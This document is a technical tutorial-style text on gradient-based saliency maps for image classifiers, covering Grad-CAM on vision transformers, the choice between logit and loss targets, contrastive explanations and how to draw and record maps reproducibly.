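Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over all positions, so positive and negative derivatives can cancel. For example, an early feature map might respond to fur and have the value 2 on both a dog and a cat. If the derivative of the dog logit is 3 at the dog and −3 at the cat, the average is zero and the feature map disappears from the heatmap. Multiplying value and derivative at each position would instead give 6 at the dog and −6 at the cat. At the last convolutional layer of a network with global average pooling, the derivative is the same at every position,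 so averaging loses nothing.

Even a harmless change to a layer can alter the Grad-CAM map. Suppose a network has three positions and two feature maps, (0, 1, 2) and (1, 0.5, 0). The class score is the sum of the first map minus the sum of the second, or 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Grad-CAM's weights are 1 and −1, so the weighted sum is (−1, 0.5, 2), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0.5, 2).

Now suppose we add a step that raises every value of the first map by 1, making it (1, 2, 3), and change the bias of the class score from 0 to −3 to cancel the addition. The score stays the same for every possible image, so the input gradient is also unchanged. Grad-CAM's weights are still 1 and −1, but the weighted sum at the new step is (0, 1.5, 3), which the ReLU does not alter. If the drawing software scales each map to a maximum of 1, the brightness of the middle position doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

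Grad-CAM therefore lacks implementation invariance. The example also applies within a single network, because the altered network contains the feature map before and after the addition, and a user could choose either. CAM has the same problem if the output layer has a bias. In the altered network, the CAM values add up to 4.5, although the score is still 1.5.

### What to decide on a vision transformer

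A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps after it cuts the image into patches, so Grad-CAM needs a substitute for them. ViT-B/16, a standard model, cuts a 224×224-pixel image into a 14×14 grid of patches, which gives 197 tokens including the class token. The tokens pass through 12 blocks, each of which mixes them by attention and then applies a small dense network to each token separately.

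Each block computes several tensors (arrays of numbers) that could serve as the feature map. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies six candidates.

| Label | Tensor | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Tokens after the block's first normalisation | One list of numbers per token |
| F2 | Attention weights | For each head, a weight for every pair of tokens |
| F3 | Output of each attention head | For each head, a short list per token |
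| F4 | Tokens after the second normalisation | One list per token |
| F5 | Output of the small dense network | One list per token |
| F6 | Tokens leaving the block | One list per token |

For F1, F4, F5 and F6, each position in a token's list serves as one feature map. For F2, each attention head does, because within a head the class token gives each patch one weight. F1 is a common choice, partly because the pytorch-grad-cam library uses it.

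A vision transformer's class token doesn't correspond to any part of the image, so it has no position in the heatmap. It can still affect the result, because Grad-CAM's weights can come either from the average derivative over the patch tokens or from the derivative at the class token. Some models have another token that represents no patch, such as the distillation token in DeiT, and the user has to decide how to handle that one too.

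The remaining 196 tokens are in reading order, so software can arrange them into a 14 × 14 grid. Treating this grid as a map of the image assumes that each token still describes the patch it started from. Attention mixes information from the whole image into every token, so the assumption becomes less reliable with each block.

For F2 and F3, one can add the attention heads and then apply the ReLU, or apply the ReLU to each head and then add. Suppose two heads contribute 3 and −2 at one patch, and 1 and 1 at another. Adding first gives 1 at the first patch and 2 at the second, so the second is brighter. Applying the ReLU first gives 3 and 2, so the first is brighter.

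With 12 blocks, six tensors and two ways to compute the weights, ViT-B/16 has 144 possible maps for one image and class, before counting the ways to combine heads. Wall and colleagues drew many of these maps for a photo of a terrier that the model had classified correctly. Some highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like an inversion of the expected picture. This example shows that "we used Grad-CAM" is not enough information to reproduce a heatmap, though a single photo can't show which choice is best or how often the maps disagree this much.

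### Why the last block can give a blank map

The obvious equivalent of the last convolutional layer is the set of tokens that leave the last block. In the standard ViT, this choice fails, because the model computes its class scores from the class token alone. Here is the calculation with one number per token and only two patches:

1. Let the class token leave the last block as t0 and the patch tokens as t1 and t2. The class score is 2·t0.
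2. The derivative of the score is 2 with respect to t0. It is 0 with respect to t1 and t2, which don't appear in the score.
3. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over the patches, which gives a weight of (0 + 0)/2 = 0.
4. The weight multiplies the patch activations, so the map is zero everywhere, whatever the image contains.

Before the attention step in the same block, the patches do affect the output, because attention mixes their values into the class token. The gradient reaches them through both the values and the attention scores.

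In the last block, F3, F4 and F5 also give the patch tokens a gradient of zero, because everything after the attention step treats each token separately. That leaves only F1 and the class token's attention weights in F2 as options. Computing Grad-CAM's weights from the class token's derivative would avoid a blank map at the other four places, but the heatmap would then show patch activations that have no effect on the class scores.

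Researchers have applied Grad-CAM at both workable places. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) used F1 in the last block of ViT-B/16 because, they explained, the final patch tokens receive no gradient. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) used the class token's part of the last attention layer. They presented this choice as the best they had found, not as a consequence of Grad-CAM's formula.

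The problem does not affect transformers that compute the class scores from the average of their patch tokens. It also does not affect the input gradient, because the backward pass continues from the class token through the attention steps to the pixels.

### How papers report their choices

Wall and colleagues also examined how researchers describe these choices. In April 2026 they searched Google Scholar for papers from 2021 onward that mentioned both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept those in the open collections of the main computer vision conferences, the proceedings of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and the journal *IEEE Access*. About 550 papers remained. After checking these by hand and adding earlier work that some of them relied on, they had 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to a model based at least partly on tokens. They read all 175 and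 sorted them by the support each gave for its method.

| Support for the method | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cites only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| Justifies the adaptation, or follows earlier work on transformers | 26 | 15% |
| Cites earlier work on transformers without stating that it used that method | 18 | 10% |
| Cites only the pytorch-grad-cam code | 17 | 10% |
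| Cites nothing | 13 | 7% |

These figures are about citations, and they are not the share of papers that left a particular choice unstated. A paper in the first row might still name its layer and tensor. The audit has no such count for the full set of 175, but it does contain a closer reading of 13 papers that introduced their own adaptation or described one in enough detail to analyse. For each choice, Wall and colleagues cite the papers that were unclear:

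- **The tensor:** 5 of 13 (38%) did not say exactly where in the network it came from.
- **Combining heads, tokens or other dimensions:** 5 of 13 (38%) left out some of the steps.
- **The class token:** 3 of 13 (23%) did not make clear what they did with it.
- **The output to differentiate:** 2 of 13 (15%) described it too broadly.

The 13 papers are among the most explicit in the collection, so the shares for the other papers are probably higher. Three other papers adopted Chefer and colleagues' version of Grad-CAM, but its description is one of the five that left out details of how to combine the results.

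The heatmaps from one of the 13, a classifier of lung nodules, cannot be reproduced from the description of the method. As described, the method gives each token a single weight and then adds up the weighted tokens. The sum has one number for each position in a token's list, rather than one for each patch, so it cannot be arranged as a grid of patches. The heatmaps must have come from some other calculation, but Wall and colleagues could not tell which.

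The audit is limited to a few publication venues, and sorting the papers took judgement. Ten of the 175 papers used models that combine convolutions with transformers, where the original Grad-CAM may apply without adaptation. Wall and colleagues also did not test whether the heatmaps were accurate, so a poorly described heatmap might still be accurate. In 135 papers (77%), the heatmap served only as an illustration. The missing details matter more in the other 40, which used the heatmap in a measurement or as part of a larger system.

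### Maps built from attention

Some methods were designed for transformers from the start, and they have requirements of their own. Attention rollout estimates how much each patch contributes to the class token by following attention weights through the network. Let A_L be the attention matrix of block L, averaged over its heads. Each row of this matrix contains the weights that one token gives to all the tokens. Nishankar and colleagues write the method as

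R_L = ½ · (A_L + I) · R_(L−1), with R_0 = I

where I is the identity matrix, which represents the part of each token that skips the attention step. The class token's row of the final matrix gives the heatmap. In a single block where the class token gives weights of 0.2 to itself, 0.5 to one patch and 0.3 to another, the row becomes 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15.

The rollout formula contains no class score, so the heatmap is the same for "cat" and "dog". Chefer and colleagues point this out, and add that rollout uses only the attention weights, ignoring the values that attention mixes and the small dense networks in each block. In their tests, rollout often highlighted irrelevant tokens.

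AttnLRP depends on the class because it starts with the class score and works backward, dividing the score among the inputs of each operation by rules that aim to preserve the total. Ordinary rules of this kind often fail on attention, so AttnLRP adds special ones. For example, where the network multiplies attention weights by values, the weights and the values each receive half of the score assigned to their product. At the softmax, AttnLRP uses a linear approximation. These rules assume a particular form of attention, so another form needs different rules.

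Nishankar and colleagues encountered this limit when they compared explanation methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers. They could apply rollout and AttnLRP only to ViT-B/16. The other six transformers have no class token that attends to the whole image, and several replace standard attention. Swin restricts attention to small windows, PVT-v2 reduces the number of keys and values, and EfficientViT replaces the softmax with a linear formula. Rules for these variants could be written, but the published AttnLRP software has none and uses generic rules instead. They left those results out because they would not have measured AttnLRP. Grad-CAM and the input gradient both ran on all eight networks, but Grad-CAM required choosing a suitable layer for each.

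## Choosing between the class score and the loss

Computing an input gradient requires choosing an output to differentiate, usually the logit of one class or the classification loss, but there is no layer to choose.

### From logit gradients to the loss gradient

The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is that class's probability, minus one for the chosen class. The chain rule multiplies each of these derivatives by the matching logit gradient and adds up the results. Let g_k be the logit gradient of class k, p_k its probability and t the chosen class. Then

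loss gradient for t = Σ_k p_k · g_k − g_t

The sum is the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. A pixel gets a large value if its effect on the score of t differs greatly from its average effect on all the scores. Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) derive the same formula in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* and point out that only the sum contains information about the other classes.

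Here is a classifier with two pixels and three classes:

- z1 = 2·x1 + x2 + 1
- z2 = 2·x1 − x2
- z3 = 2·x1 − 2

When both pixels are 1, the logits are 4, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The logit gradients are (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), so the logit gradient for class 1 is largest for the first pixel. But raising that pixel raises all three logits equally, which doesn't change any probability. Subtracting (2, 1) from the probability-weighted average of the logit gradients, (2, 0.89), gives a loss gradient of about (0, −0.11) for class 1, which is zero for the first pixel.

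Both gradients are correct. The logit gradient shows how each input affects one class's score, while the loss gradient shows how it affects that score relative to the other classes' scores. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) noted that an input contributing equally to every class has no effect on the softmax output.

The sign of the loss gradient is easy to misread because a negative value, like the second pixel's, is evidence for the class. Flipping the sign gives the gradient of the log-probability, where positive values are evidence for the class. The sign doesn't matter if the picture shows only absolute values.

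Some software differentiates the probability instead. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show that the gradient of the probability is the loss gradient multiplied by −p_t. For a single image, the two maps therefore differ only in sign and scale.

### Saturation and rescaling

Suppose we change the constant in z1 from 1 to 7, which raises the top logit to 10. The logit gradients stay the same, but class 1 now has a probability of 0.9998, and the second entry of its loss gradient shrinks from −0.11 to about −0.0003. This is saturation again, but here the softmax causes it. The probability is already so close to 1 that a small change to the image can hardly lower the loss any further.

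Rearranging the formula shows what has changed:

loss gradient for t = −(1 − p_t) · (g_t − Σ_(s≠t) α_s · g_s), with α_s = p_s / (1 − p_t)

The weights α_s are the other classes' shares of the remaining probability, so they add up to 1. In the example, the expression in the second pair of brackets is (0, 1.73) whether the top logit is 4 or 10. Only the factor 1 − p_t changes, from 0.064 to 0.00017. This factor is the same for every pixel, so dividing each map by its largest absolute value removes it, and the two maps then look identical.

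Rounding can make this repair fail when the model is extremely confident. If the top logit is 20, the probability of class 1 is about 0.000000008 below 1, a difference too small for the 32-bit numbers that most deep-learning software uses. The software stores the probability as exactly 1, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the top logit becomes zero. The tiny derivatives for the other two logits are not rounded to zero, because 32-bit numbers can represent small values near zero. The computed gradient is therefore roughly (1.5, −0.6) times 10⁻⁸ instead of (0, −1.3) times 10⁻⁸. After rescaling, the first pixel is the brightest, even though it has no effect on the prediction.

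Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, reports a case in which a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, identified an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Grad-CAM failed to highlight the animal when computed from the probability, but highlighted it when computed from the logit.

Rescaling can also hide a real difference between images. In the example, a small change to the second pixel affects the loss almost 400 times as much when the top logit is 4 as when it is 10, but the rescaled maps are the same. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) summed the absolute values of the loss gradient for each of 10,000 ImageNet photos and tried to mislead each model by altering the photos slightly. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the sum averaged 3,021 on photos where the attack succeeded and 0.030 where it failed.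 Rescaling each map separately would make both groups look equally strong. Their own figure shows rescaled maps, but with the sum printed beside each one.

However, a prediction can be easy to change even when its loss gradient is tiny. The attack failed on only about 25 of the 10,000 photos, and a stronger set of attacks reduced the model's accuracy to zero. The small gradients may have reflected very confident predictions.

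### Changing the logit gradient without changing the predictions

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, argue that the logit gradient may reveal little about how a model distinguishes classes. Adding any differentiable function of the image, h(x), to every logit changes every logit gradient by the gradient of h. The probabilities, the loss and the loss gradient stay the same for every image, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

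For example, adding 5·x2 − 2·x1 to all three logits above changes the class 1 logit gradient from (2, 1) to (0, 6). The map now highlights only the second pixel, although the classifier makes the same predictions with the same confidence. A suitable h could turn the map for a photo of a dog into a drawing of a bicycle. Adding h doesn't change the difference between two classes' logit gradients, because the gradient of h cancels in the subtraction.

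This is consistent with implementation invariance, because the altered network computes different logits and so can have different logit gradients. But if we regard the probabilities as the classifier's output, the two networks compute the same function, and only the loss gradient is the same for both.

*How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the effect with two output layers for the same frozen network. The layers' weights differed only by an amount shared across all classes, so their predictions were identical. The paper applied layer-wise relevance propagation to both, using a grid of photos from different classes, and measured how much of the positive evidence fell on the correct photo. The share was 65.7% for one output layer and 11.9% for the other.

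Layer-based maps have the same weakness. Adding any one pattern to the maps of all classes leaves the predictions unchanged. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes this for class activation maps. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove it for HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies activations by derivatives at each position.

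Ordinary training may not produce shared functions as large as those in these examples. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits always add up to zero, because the probabilities add up to 1. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the output layer's weights over all classes at its starting value, which is usually small. Weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, reduces it further. The average logit is then likely to depend only weakly on the image. A few similar classes can still share features, so their logit gradients can look alike.

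Training with binary cross-entropy is another way to limit the problem. This loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so adding the same amount to every logit changes it, unlike softmax cross-entropy. Gairola and colleagues found that output layers trained this way gave explanations that located objects better, across several networks and explanation methods. They suspected the improvement came from removing the freedom to shift all logits together, although the two losses could also lead to different weights for other reasons.

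Srinivas and Fleuret recommend avoiding tools based on logit gradients where possible. They suggest that these gradients usually look meaningful, even though they could look like anything, because the logits contain an implicit model of the images in each class.

Two models can have nearly equal losses everywhere and still have very different loss gradients. Adding a small, rapid ripple, ε·sin(m·x), to the loss changes it by at most ε but can change its derivative by as much as m·ε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by no more than 0.001, while the derivative can change by 10, far more than the −0.11 in the earlier example. Two models are therefore guaranteed to have the same loss gradient only if their predictions match exactly, including at inputs between the tested images.

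Srinivas and Fleuret also warn that noise from training could dominate the tiny loss gradients of confident predictions. This applies to noise added to the loss itself, but less to noise in the logit gradients, because the factor 1 − p_t shrinks that noise along with the rest of the gradient.

### Explaining one class against the others

When people ask why a model chose one class, they often want to know why it didn't choose another. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, propose explanations that answer this question directly. They compare three ways to subtract the other classes from a logit explanation:

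- **Mean contrast** subtracts the plain average over the other classes.
- **Max contrast** subtracts only the highest-scoring other class.
- **Weighted contrast** subtracts an average weighted by α_s, so likely alternatives count more.

For class 1 in the example, these give (0, 1.5), (0, 2) and (0, 1.73). Weighted contrast is the bracketed expression in the rearranged formula, so for plain gradients it is the loss gradient without the factor −(1 − p_t). One backward pass from the probability gives the same picture, apart from scale, so a separate explanation for every class isn't needed.

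Wang and Wang's experiments on bird photos show why the choice of weights matters. With 200 species, mean contrast gave almost the same Grad-CAM maps as the logit alone. This suggests that their network's logits shared little, since mean contrast removes anything they all share. Max contrast ignored the third most likely species, and its maps for the top two were exact opposites. In one photo, the bird's head supported both the first and third species, and only weighted contrast showed that it supported the third more.

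One test of plain gradients slightly altered 50,000 ImageNet photos by moving each pixel value in the direction given by the sign of the explanation. Weighted contrast raised the target class's probability and the accuracy the most across nine convolutional networks. Increases in the logit did not match increases in accuracy. These results are expected, because the loss gradient is defined by how the log-probability changes. The experiment mainly confirms that the definition still works for finite steps.

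A second test is more informative because it made large changes to the images. Wang and Wang selected bird photos for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They kept the regions that a Grad-CAM map marked positive for that species and blurred the rest. The average probability of that species, counting only the top two, rose from 0.290 to 0.406 with ordinary maps and to 0.776 with weighted contrast. The measure favours contrastive maps because it compares two classes, but the difference is large.

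In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated both tests with their own code. In the bird test, the probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with ordinary maps and to 0.759 with weighted contrast. They also extended the method to a vision transformer. But their heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the originals, probably because the original paper did not explain how its heatmaps were drawn. They had to correct an equation, and also the limit on pixel changes, from the published 0.001 to 0.003.

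For a classifier with two classes and a single logit, this choice hardly matters. The logit's sign indicates which class the model favours, so the logit already compares the two classes. Its gradient and the loss gradient differ only in scale and possibly sign. If a two-class model has two logits, differentiating their difference has the same effect.

### The case for the logit

Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits to probabilities when they generated images to represent a class. They started from a blank image and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the class's logit, with a penalty on large pixel values. A class's probability can rise merely because the logits of other classes fall, so they maximised the logit to keep the image focused on the class itself. They also tried maximising the probability, but the resulting images were less visually distinct.

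The same reasoning applies to gradient maps. Suppose the example had a third pixel that lowered the class 2 logit by 1 per unit and affected nothing else. The logit gradient for class 1 would be zero at this pixel, but the loss gradient would be −0.047, because increasing the pixel makes class 1 more probable without changing its score. The loss gradient is therefore useful to someone who wants to know why the model preferred class 1 to class 2, but misleading to someone looking for the features of class 1.

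There is also some evidence that logits are better for locating the relevant pixels. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) used networks trained to predict a particular class whenever an image contained a hidden watermark. Because the watermark caused the prediction, the correct location was known. Gradient-based methods found more of the watermark's pixels when explaining logits than when explaining probabilities. But the results were mixed on a second measure, which replaced the highlighted pixels with clean ones and checked whether the model still predicted the watermark's class. The differences also shrank as the number of classes increased.

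Lerma and Lucas generally favour the probability, except for methods whose gradients vanish when the model is confident. Wang and Wang conclude that the choice should depend on the purpose, because explanations of logits locate objects better, while explanations of probabilities show more of the contrast between classes.

Several other targets are meant to combine the advantages of the class score and the loss. Cai adds the logit to the log-probability, which prevents the map from vanishing but also brings back whatever the logits share. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which presents DeepLIFT, subtracts the average contribution to all classes from the contribution to the chosen logit. Another option is the log-odds, the logarithm of p_t / (1 − p_t). Its gradient is exactly the weighted contrast, and software can compute it from the logits without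 rounding the probability to 1.

| Target for class 1 | Gradient, top logit 4 | Gradient, top logit 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Loss | (0, −0.11) | (0, −0.0003) |
| Probability | (0, 0.10) | (0, 0.0003) |
| Logit plus log-probability | (2, 1.11) | (2, 1.0003) |
| Logit minus the average logit | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Log-odds | (0, 1.73) | (0, 1.73) |

In this example, only the gradients of the last two targets are zero at the first pixel and stay the same size when the model becomes more confident. For a single map of what separates a class from its alternatives, the log-odds is a good default. The loss is better when the size of the gradient matters too, such as when comparing how much small changes affect the loss on different photos.

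Wang and Wang note that PyTorch classifiers usually return logits, so explanation software often explains the logit even when the method's inventors intended the probability. It is therefore worth checking which target a program uses.

### Which class to explain

Both the logit and the loss require a choice of class. Simonyan and colleagues drew maps for the class that the model ranked highest, while Itazuri and colleagues used the true class, as did Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. The two choices give the same map when the model classifies the input correctly.

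When a classifier is wrong, a map for the class it predicted can help explain the mistake, while a map for the correct class can show what might correct it. In one of Wang and Wang's examples, a network gave a photo of a black-footed albatross a probability of 0.731 for northern fulmar and only 0.221 for the correct species. When they blurred the areas that the weighted-contrast Grad-CAM map marked as evidence against the albatross, its probability rose to 0.835. When they used the ordinary Grad-CAM map for the albatross instead, it fell to 0.013.

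Cai recommends using the predicted class, partly because users often don't know the true one. Using the true class can also confuse an evaluation of explanation methods, since poor results might come from the model's mistakes rather than the explanations. In one of Cai's examples, a network mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead. The map for "hammerhead" highlighted the tiger shark's tail, so a user might infer that the network made the mistake because the tail resembles a hammerhead.

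One can also choose a class that is neither true nor predicted, to see what input changes would make the model more likely to select it. In the two-pixel example, the loss gradients for classes 2 and 3 are (0, 1.89) and (0, 0.89). When the top logit rises to 10, they become about (0, 2) and (0, 1), while the gradient for class 1 vanishes. The gradient of the probability would vanish for all three classes, because it also contains the factor p_t, which is close to zero for classes 2 and 3.

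This difference in size matters in an average of loss gradients over many photos. When the loss uses the true labels, confident correct predictions add almost nothing to the average, while the gradients from confident mistakes are not shrunk in this way. The average can therefore mostly reflect the model's errors, even if the model is usually right.

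## Drawing and recording the map so that others can reproduce it

Once someone has chosen a class and a target, making a gradient map takes about a dozen lines of code. The remaining choices are mostly about how to turn the derivatives into a picture. These choices can change which pixels look important, so others need to know them to reproduce the picture.

### The procedure

1. Load a particular set of trained weights and freeze them.
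2. Switch the model to evaluation mode, which turns off the random steps that some layers use during training.
3. Preprocess the image as the model requires, and mark the result as the variable to differentiate with respect to.
4. Run the model and choose the class and the target.
5. Compute the derivative of the target with respect to every input value.
6. Combine the derivatives for red, green and blue into one value per pixel.
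7. Scale the values to the range that a screen can show.
8. Draw the picture, and save the unscaled derivatives with it.

Here is the procedure in PyTorch for ResNet-50, with the step numbers as comments. The target is the logit of the predicted class.

```python
import torch
from PIL import Image
from torchvision.models import resnet50, ResNet50_Weights

weights = ResNet50_Weights.IMAGENET1K_V2
model = resnet50(weights=weights).requires_grad_(False)            # 1
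model.eval()                                                       # 2
photo = Image.open("dog.jpg").convert("RGB")
x = weights.transforms()(photo).unsqueeze(0).requires_grad_(True)  # 3
logits = model(x)
c = logits.argmax().item()                                         # 4
g = torch.autograd.grad(logits[0, c], x)[0][0]                     # 5
m = g.abs().amax(dim=0)                                            # 6
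m = m / m.max()                                                    # 7
Image.fromarray((255 * m).byte().numpy()).save("map.png")          # 8
torch.save({"input": x.detach(), "gradient": g}, "map.pt")         # 8
```

To explain a vision transformer instead, one replaces the model and its weights with `vit_b_16` and `ViT_B_16_Weights`. The steps that compute and draw the gradient stay the same. For a loss gradient, one replaces `logits[0, c]` with the cross-entropy. PyTorch's cross-entropy function averages over the batch by default, so an image's loss gradient is 32 times smaller in a batch of 32 than alone.

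A simple way to check the code is to compare a few derivatives with estimates from small changes to the input, using 64-bit numbers to limit rounding errors.

### Combining the colour channels

Suppose the derivatives for red, green and blue are (3, −3, 0) at one pixel and (2, 2, 2) at another. The rule for combining the three derivatives determines which pixel looks brighter.

| Rule | (3, −3, 0) | (2, 2, 2) | What it measures, for small changes |
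|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum magnitude | 3 | 2 | The strongest effect of changing a single colour |
| Sum | 0 | 6 | The effect of raising all three colours equally |
| Sum of magnitudes | 6 | 6 | The strongest effect if every colour can move by one unit |
| L2 norm | 4.2 | 3.5 | The strongest effect of a colour change of length one |

Simonyan and colleagues used the maximum magnitude, which makes the first pixel brighter. The sum makes it black, which would be misleading for a classifier that distinguishes ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, because a shift from green to red should change its score. But the sum, unlike the other three rules, keeps its sign, so it can show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

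### Normalisation, scaling and clipping

Preprocessing usually normalises each colour channel by subtracting the channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both measured on the training images. The code above takes derivatives with respect to these normalised values. By the chain rule, dividing each derivative by its channel's standard deviation gives the derivative with respect to the original pixel value.

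For ImageNet models, the channel standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Dividing by them to convert the derivatives to the original units makes all the derivatives about 4.4 times larger, which hardly changes the picture after scaling. The conversion can matter much more for other kinds of image. For example, a satellite image might have a red channel with a standard deviation of 0.1 and an infrared channel with a standard deviation of 0.3. If pixel A has normalised derivatives of (2, 0) and pixel B has (0, 3), B is brighter in the map. In the original units, A has a derivative of 20 and B has 10, so A is brighter. Normalised derivatives measure the effect per standard deviation of a channel, while unnormalised ones measure it per unit of recorded brightness.

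Preprocessing also changes which part of the photo the map covers. The procedure supplied with the ResNet-50 weights in the code shrinks the photo's shorter side to 232 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224 pixels, which removes 38% of the area of a 3:2 photo. Anyone who lays the map over the photo should use the cropped version, or the bright spots will be in the wrong places.

Scaling raises a different problem, because a few pixels often have much larger derivatives than the rest. Suppose four pixels have the values 1, 5, 20 and 100. Dividing by the largest gives brightnesses of 0.01, 0.05, 0.2 and 1, so most of the picture is nearly black. A common remedy is percentile clipping, which lowers every value above a chosen percentile to that percentile before scaling. Clipping at 20 gives 0.05, 0.25, 1 and 1. More of the map is visible, but the fivefold difference between the two strongest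 pixels has disappeared. In a map of 224 by 224 pixels, clipping at the 99th percentile gives about 500 pixels the same full brightness, and a reader can't tell whether one of them has a much larger derivative than the others.

Maps that keep the sign of the gradient need a colour scale that gives zero the same colour in every map. If software draws the lowest value as black and the highest as white, zero is dark grey in a map that runs from −1 to 3 and light grey in one that runs from −3 to 1.

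Choices about how to draw the map affect the picture enough that *SmoothGrad* (2017) presents lessons about visualising gradient maps as one of its two contributions. Saving the signed, unscaled derivatives, which can't be recovered from a finished picture, avoids most of the difficulty because anyone can then redraw the map with different choices.

A single backward pass also won't reproduce the maps in "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks". Simonyan and colleagues cropped and reflected each image to make ten versions, computed a map for each, and averaged the maps. They took magnitudes before averaging, so positive and negative derivatives did not cancel. For a pixel with derivatives of 2 in one crop and −2 in another, averaging the magnitudes gives 2, while averaging the derivatives gives 0. They don't explain how they aligned the ten maps or treated pixels near the edge, which appear in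 fewer crops, so anyone trying to match the figures would have to guess.

### Same weights, same map

People call a map "reproducible" in three senses: running the same weights on the same image again gives the same map, a second person who writes new code from a description gets that map too, or a model retrained from scratch gives a similar one. A plain gradient can meet the first two standards almost perfectly, but it often fails the third.

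An input gradient is a derivative, so the weights, the input and the target determine it completely. There are no random samples to draw, and no baseline image or internal layer to choose.

A description of the map has to correctly name the output whose gradient is taken. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) describe the method of Simonyan and colleagues as the gradient of a class's probability or log-probability, but the original paper used the logit. A programmer working from the 2025 description would get a different map.

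Even with the same target, several technical details can make two maps differ. One is dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training and scales up the rest to compensate. In the two-class dense network from earlier, the class 1 logit gradient at (1, 2) is (1, 0.5), and all of it passes through the second hidden unit. If the model were still in training mode, with a dropout rate of one half in the hidden layer, about half of the runs would remove that unit and give (0, 0). The others would double its activation and give (2, 1), so no run would give the correct gradient.

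Batch normalisation causes a similar problem. This layer subtracts a mean from its inputs and divides by a standard deviation. In evaluation mode it uses values saved during training, but in training mode it calculates them from the current batch, so an image's map depends on which other images are in the batch. Each run in training mode normally also updates the saved values, even when the weights are frozen, so the model changes slightly.

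Image libraries differ in how they shrink a photo. For a row of pixels that alternates between 0 and 255, averaging each pair of neighbours gives 127.5 everywhere, while keeping every second pixel gives either all 0 or all 255. The difference is smaller for real photos, but it can arise even within one library. Older versions of torchvision, PyTorch's image library, smoothed PIL images while shrinking them, but did not smooth PyTorch tensors by default. Sharing the preprocessed input, as the code above allows, removes this source of variation.

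Rounding is harder to eliminate. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between chips, software versions and sometimes runs. The effect on a derivative is usually tiny, but if a ReLU's input is very close to zero, rounding can switch the unit on or off, which makes the gradient jump.

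PyTorch has a setting that allows only deterministic algorithms, which helps repeated runs match on the same machine with the same software. Maps made on different machines may not be identical, so it makes more sense to check that they agree within a small tolerance.

### Settings that other methods add

The following table lists the main settings of several explanation methods, except those they all share, such as the model, the input, the target and how to draw the result.

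| Method | Additional settings |
|---|---|
| Plain input gradient | None |
| SmoothGrad | Number of noisy copies, amount of noise, random seed |
| Integrated Gradients | Baseline, path, number of steps |
| Grad-CAM | Layer, and on transformers the tensor and the treatment of tokens |
| Sliding patch | Patch size, step between positions, fill colour |
| LIME | Number of regions, number of samples, random seed |
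| Meaningful Perturbation | Blur radius, number of steps, starting mask |

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how much such settings matter. They used 1,735 ImageNet photos that four classifiers all identified correctly. The classifiers were GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained version of each (trained on images altered to mislead it). For each method, they changed one setting at a time and compared the resulting maps.

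The sliding-patch method covers one square of the image at a time and records how the class probability changes. In a demonstration with a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on a blank background, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps because they hid too little of the ball. With a ball 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was bigger than the ball. A user who doesn't know the size of the relevant object in advance has no good way to choose the patch size.

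Changing a 53-pixel patch by one pixel left the maps almost the same, but for the two ordinary classifiers, the error in locating the object still varied by about 10% of its average.

LIME hides random combinations of image regions and fits a linear model to the results. Its maps changed when only the random seed changed. Bansal and colleagues measured the maps' accuracy by adding the highest-ranked pixels to a blank image and recording how quickly the class probability rose. Changing the number of regions made this score vary 130.5 times as much as changing the seed did. For Meaningful Perturbation, which learns where to blur an image so that the classifier no longer recognises the class, changing the number of steps had 74 times the effect of changing the seed.

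These ratios exaggerate the difference for any single photo because they are based on scores averaged over all the photos. Random differences between seeds mostly cancel in such an average, but a change in the number of regions or steps can shift the scores of many photos in the same direction. The seed is still a concern for someone explaining one photo with LIME.

Bansal and colleagues classify plain gradients as having no such settings in principle. They put maps built from convolutional feature maps in the same category, which overlooks the choice of layer. Many Grad-CAM papers on transformers describe that choice poorly. A method without settings isn't necessarily more useful, because people introduced many of the extra settings to deal with weaknesses of plain gradients, such as noise and saturation.

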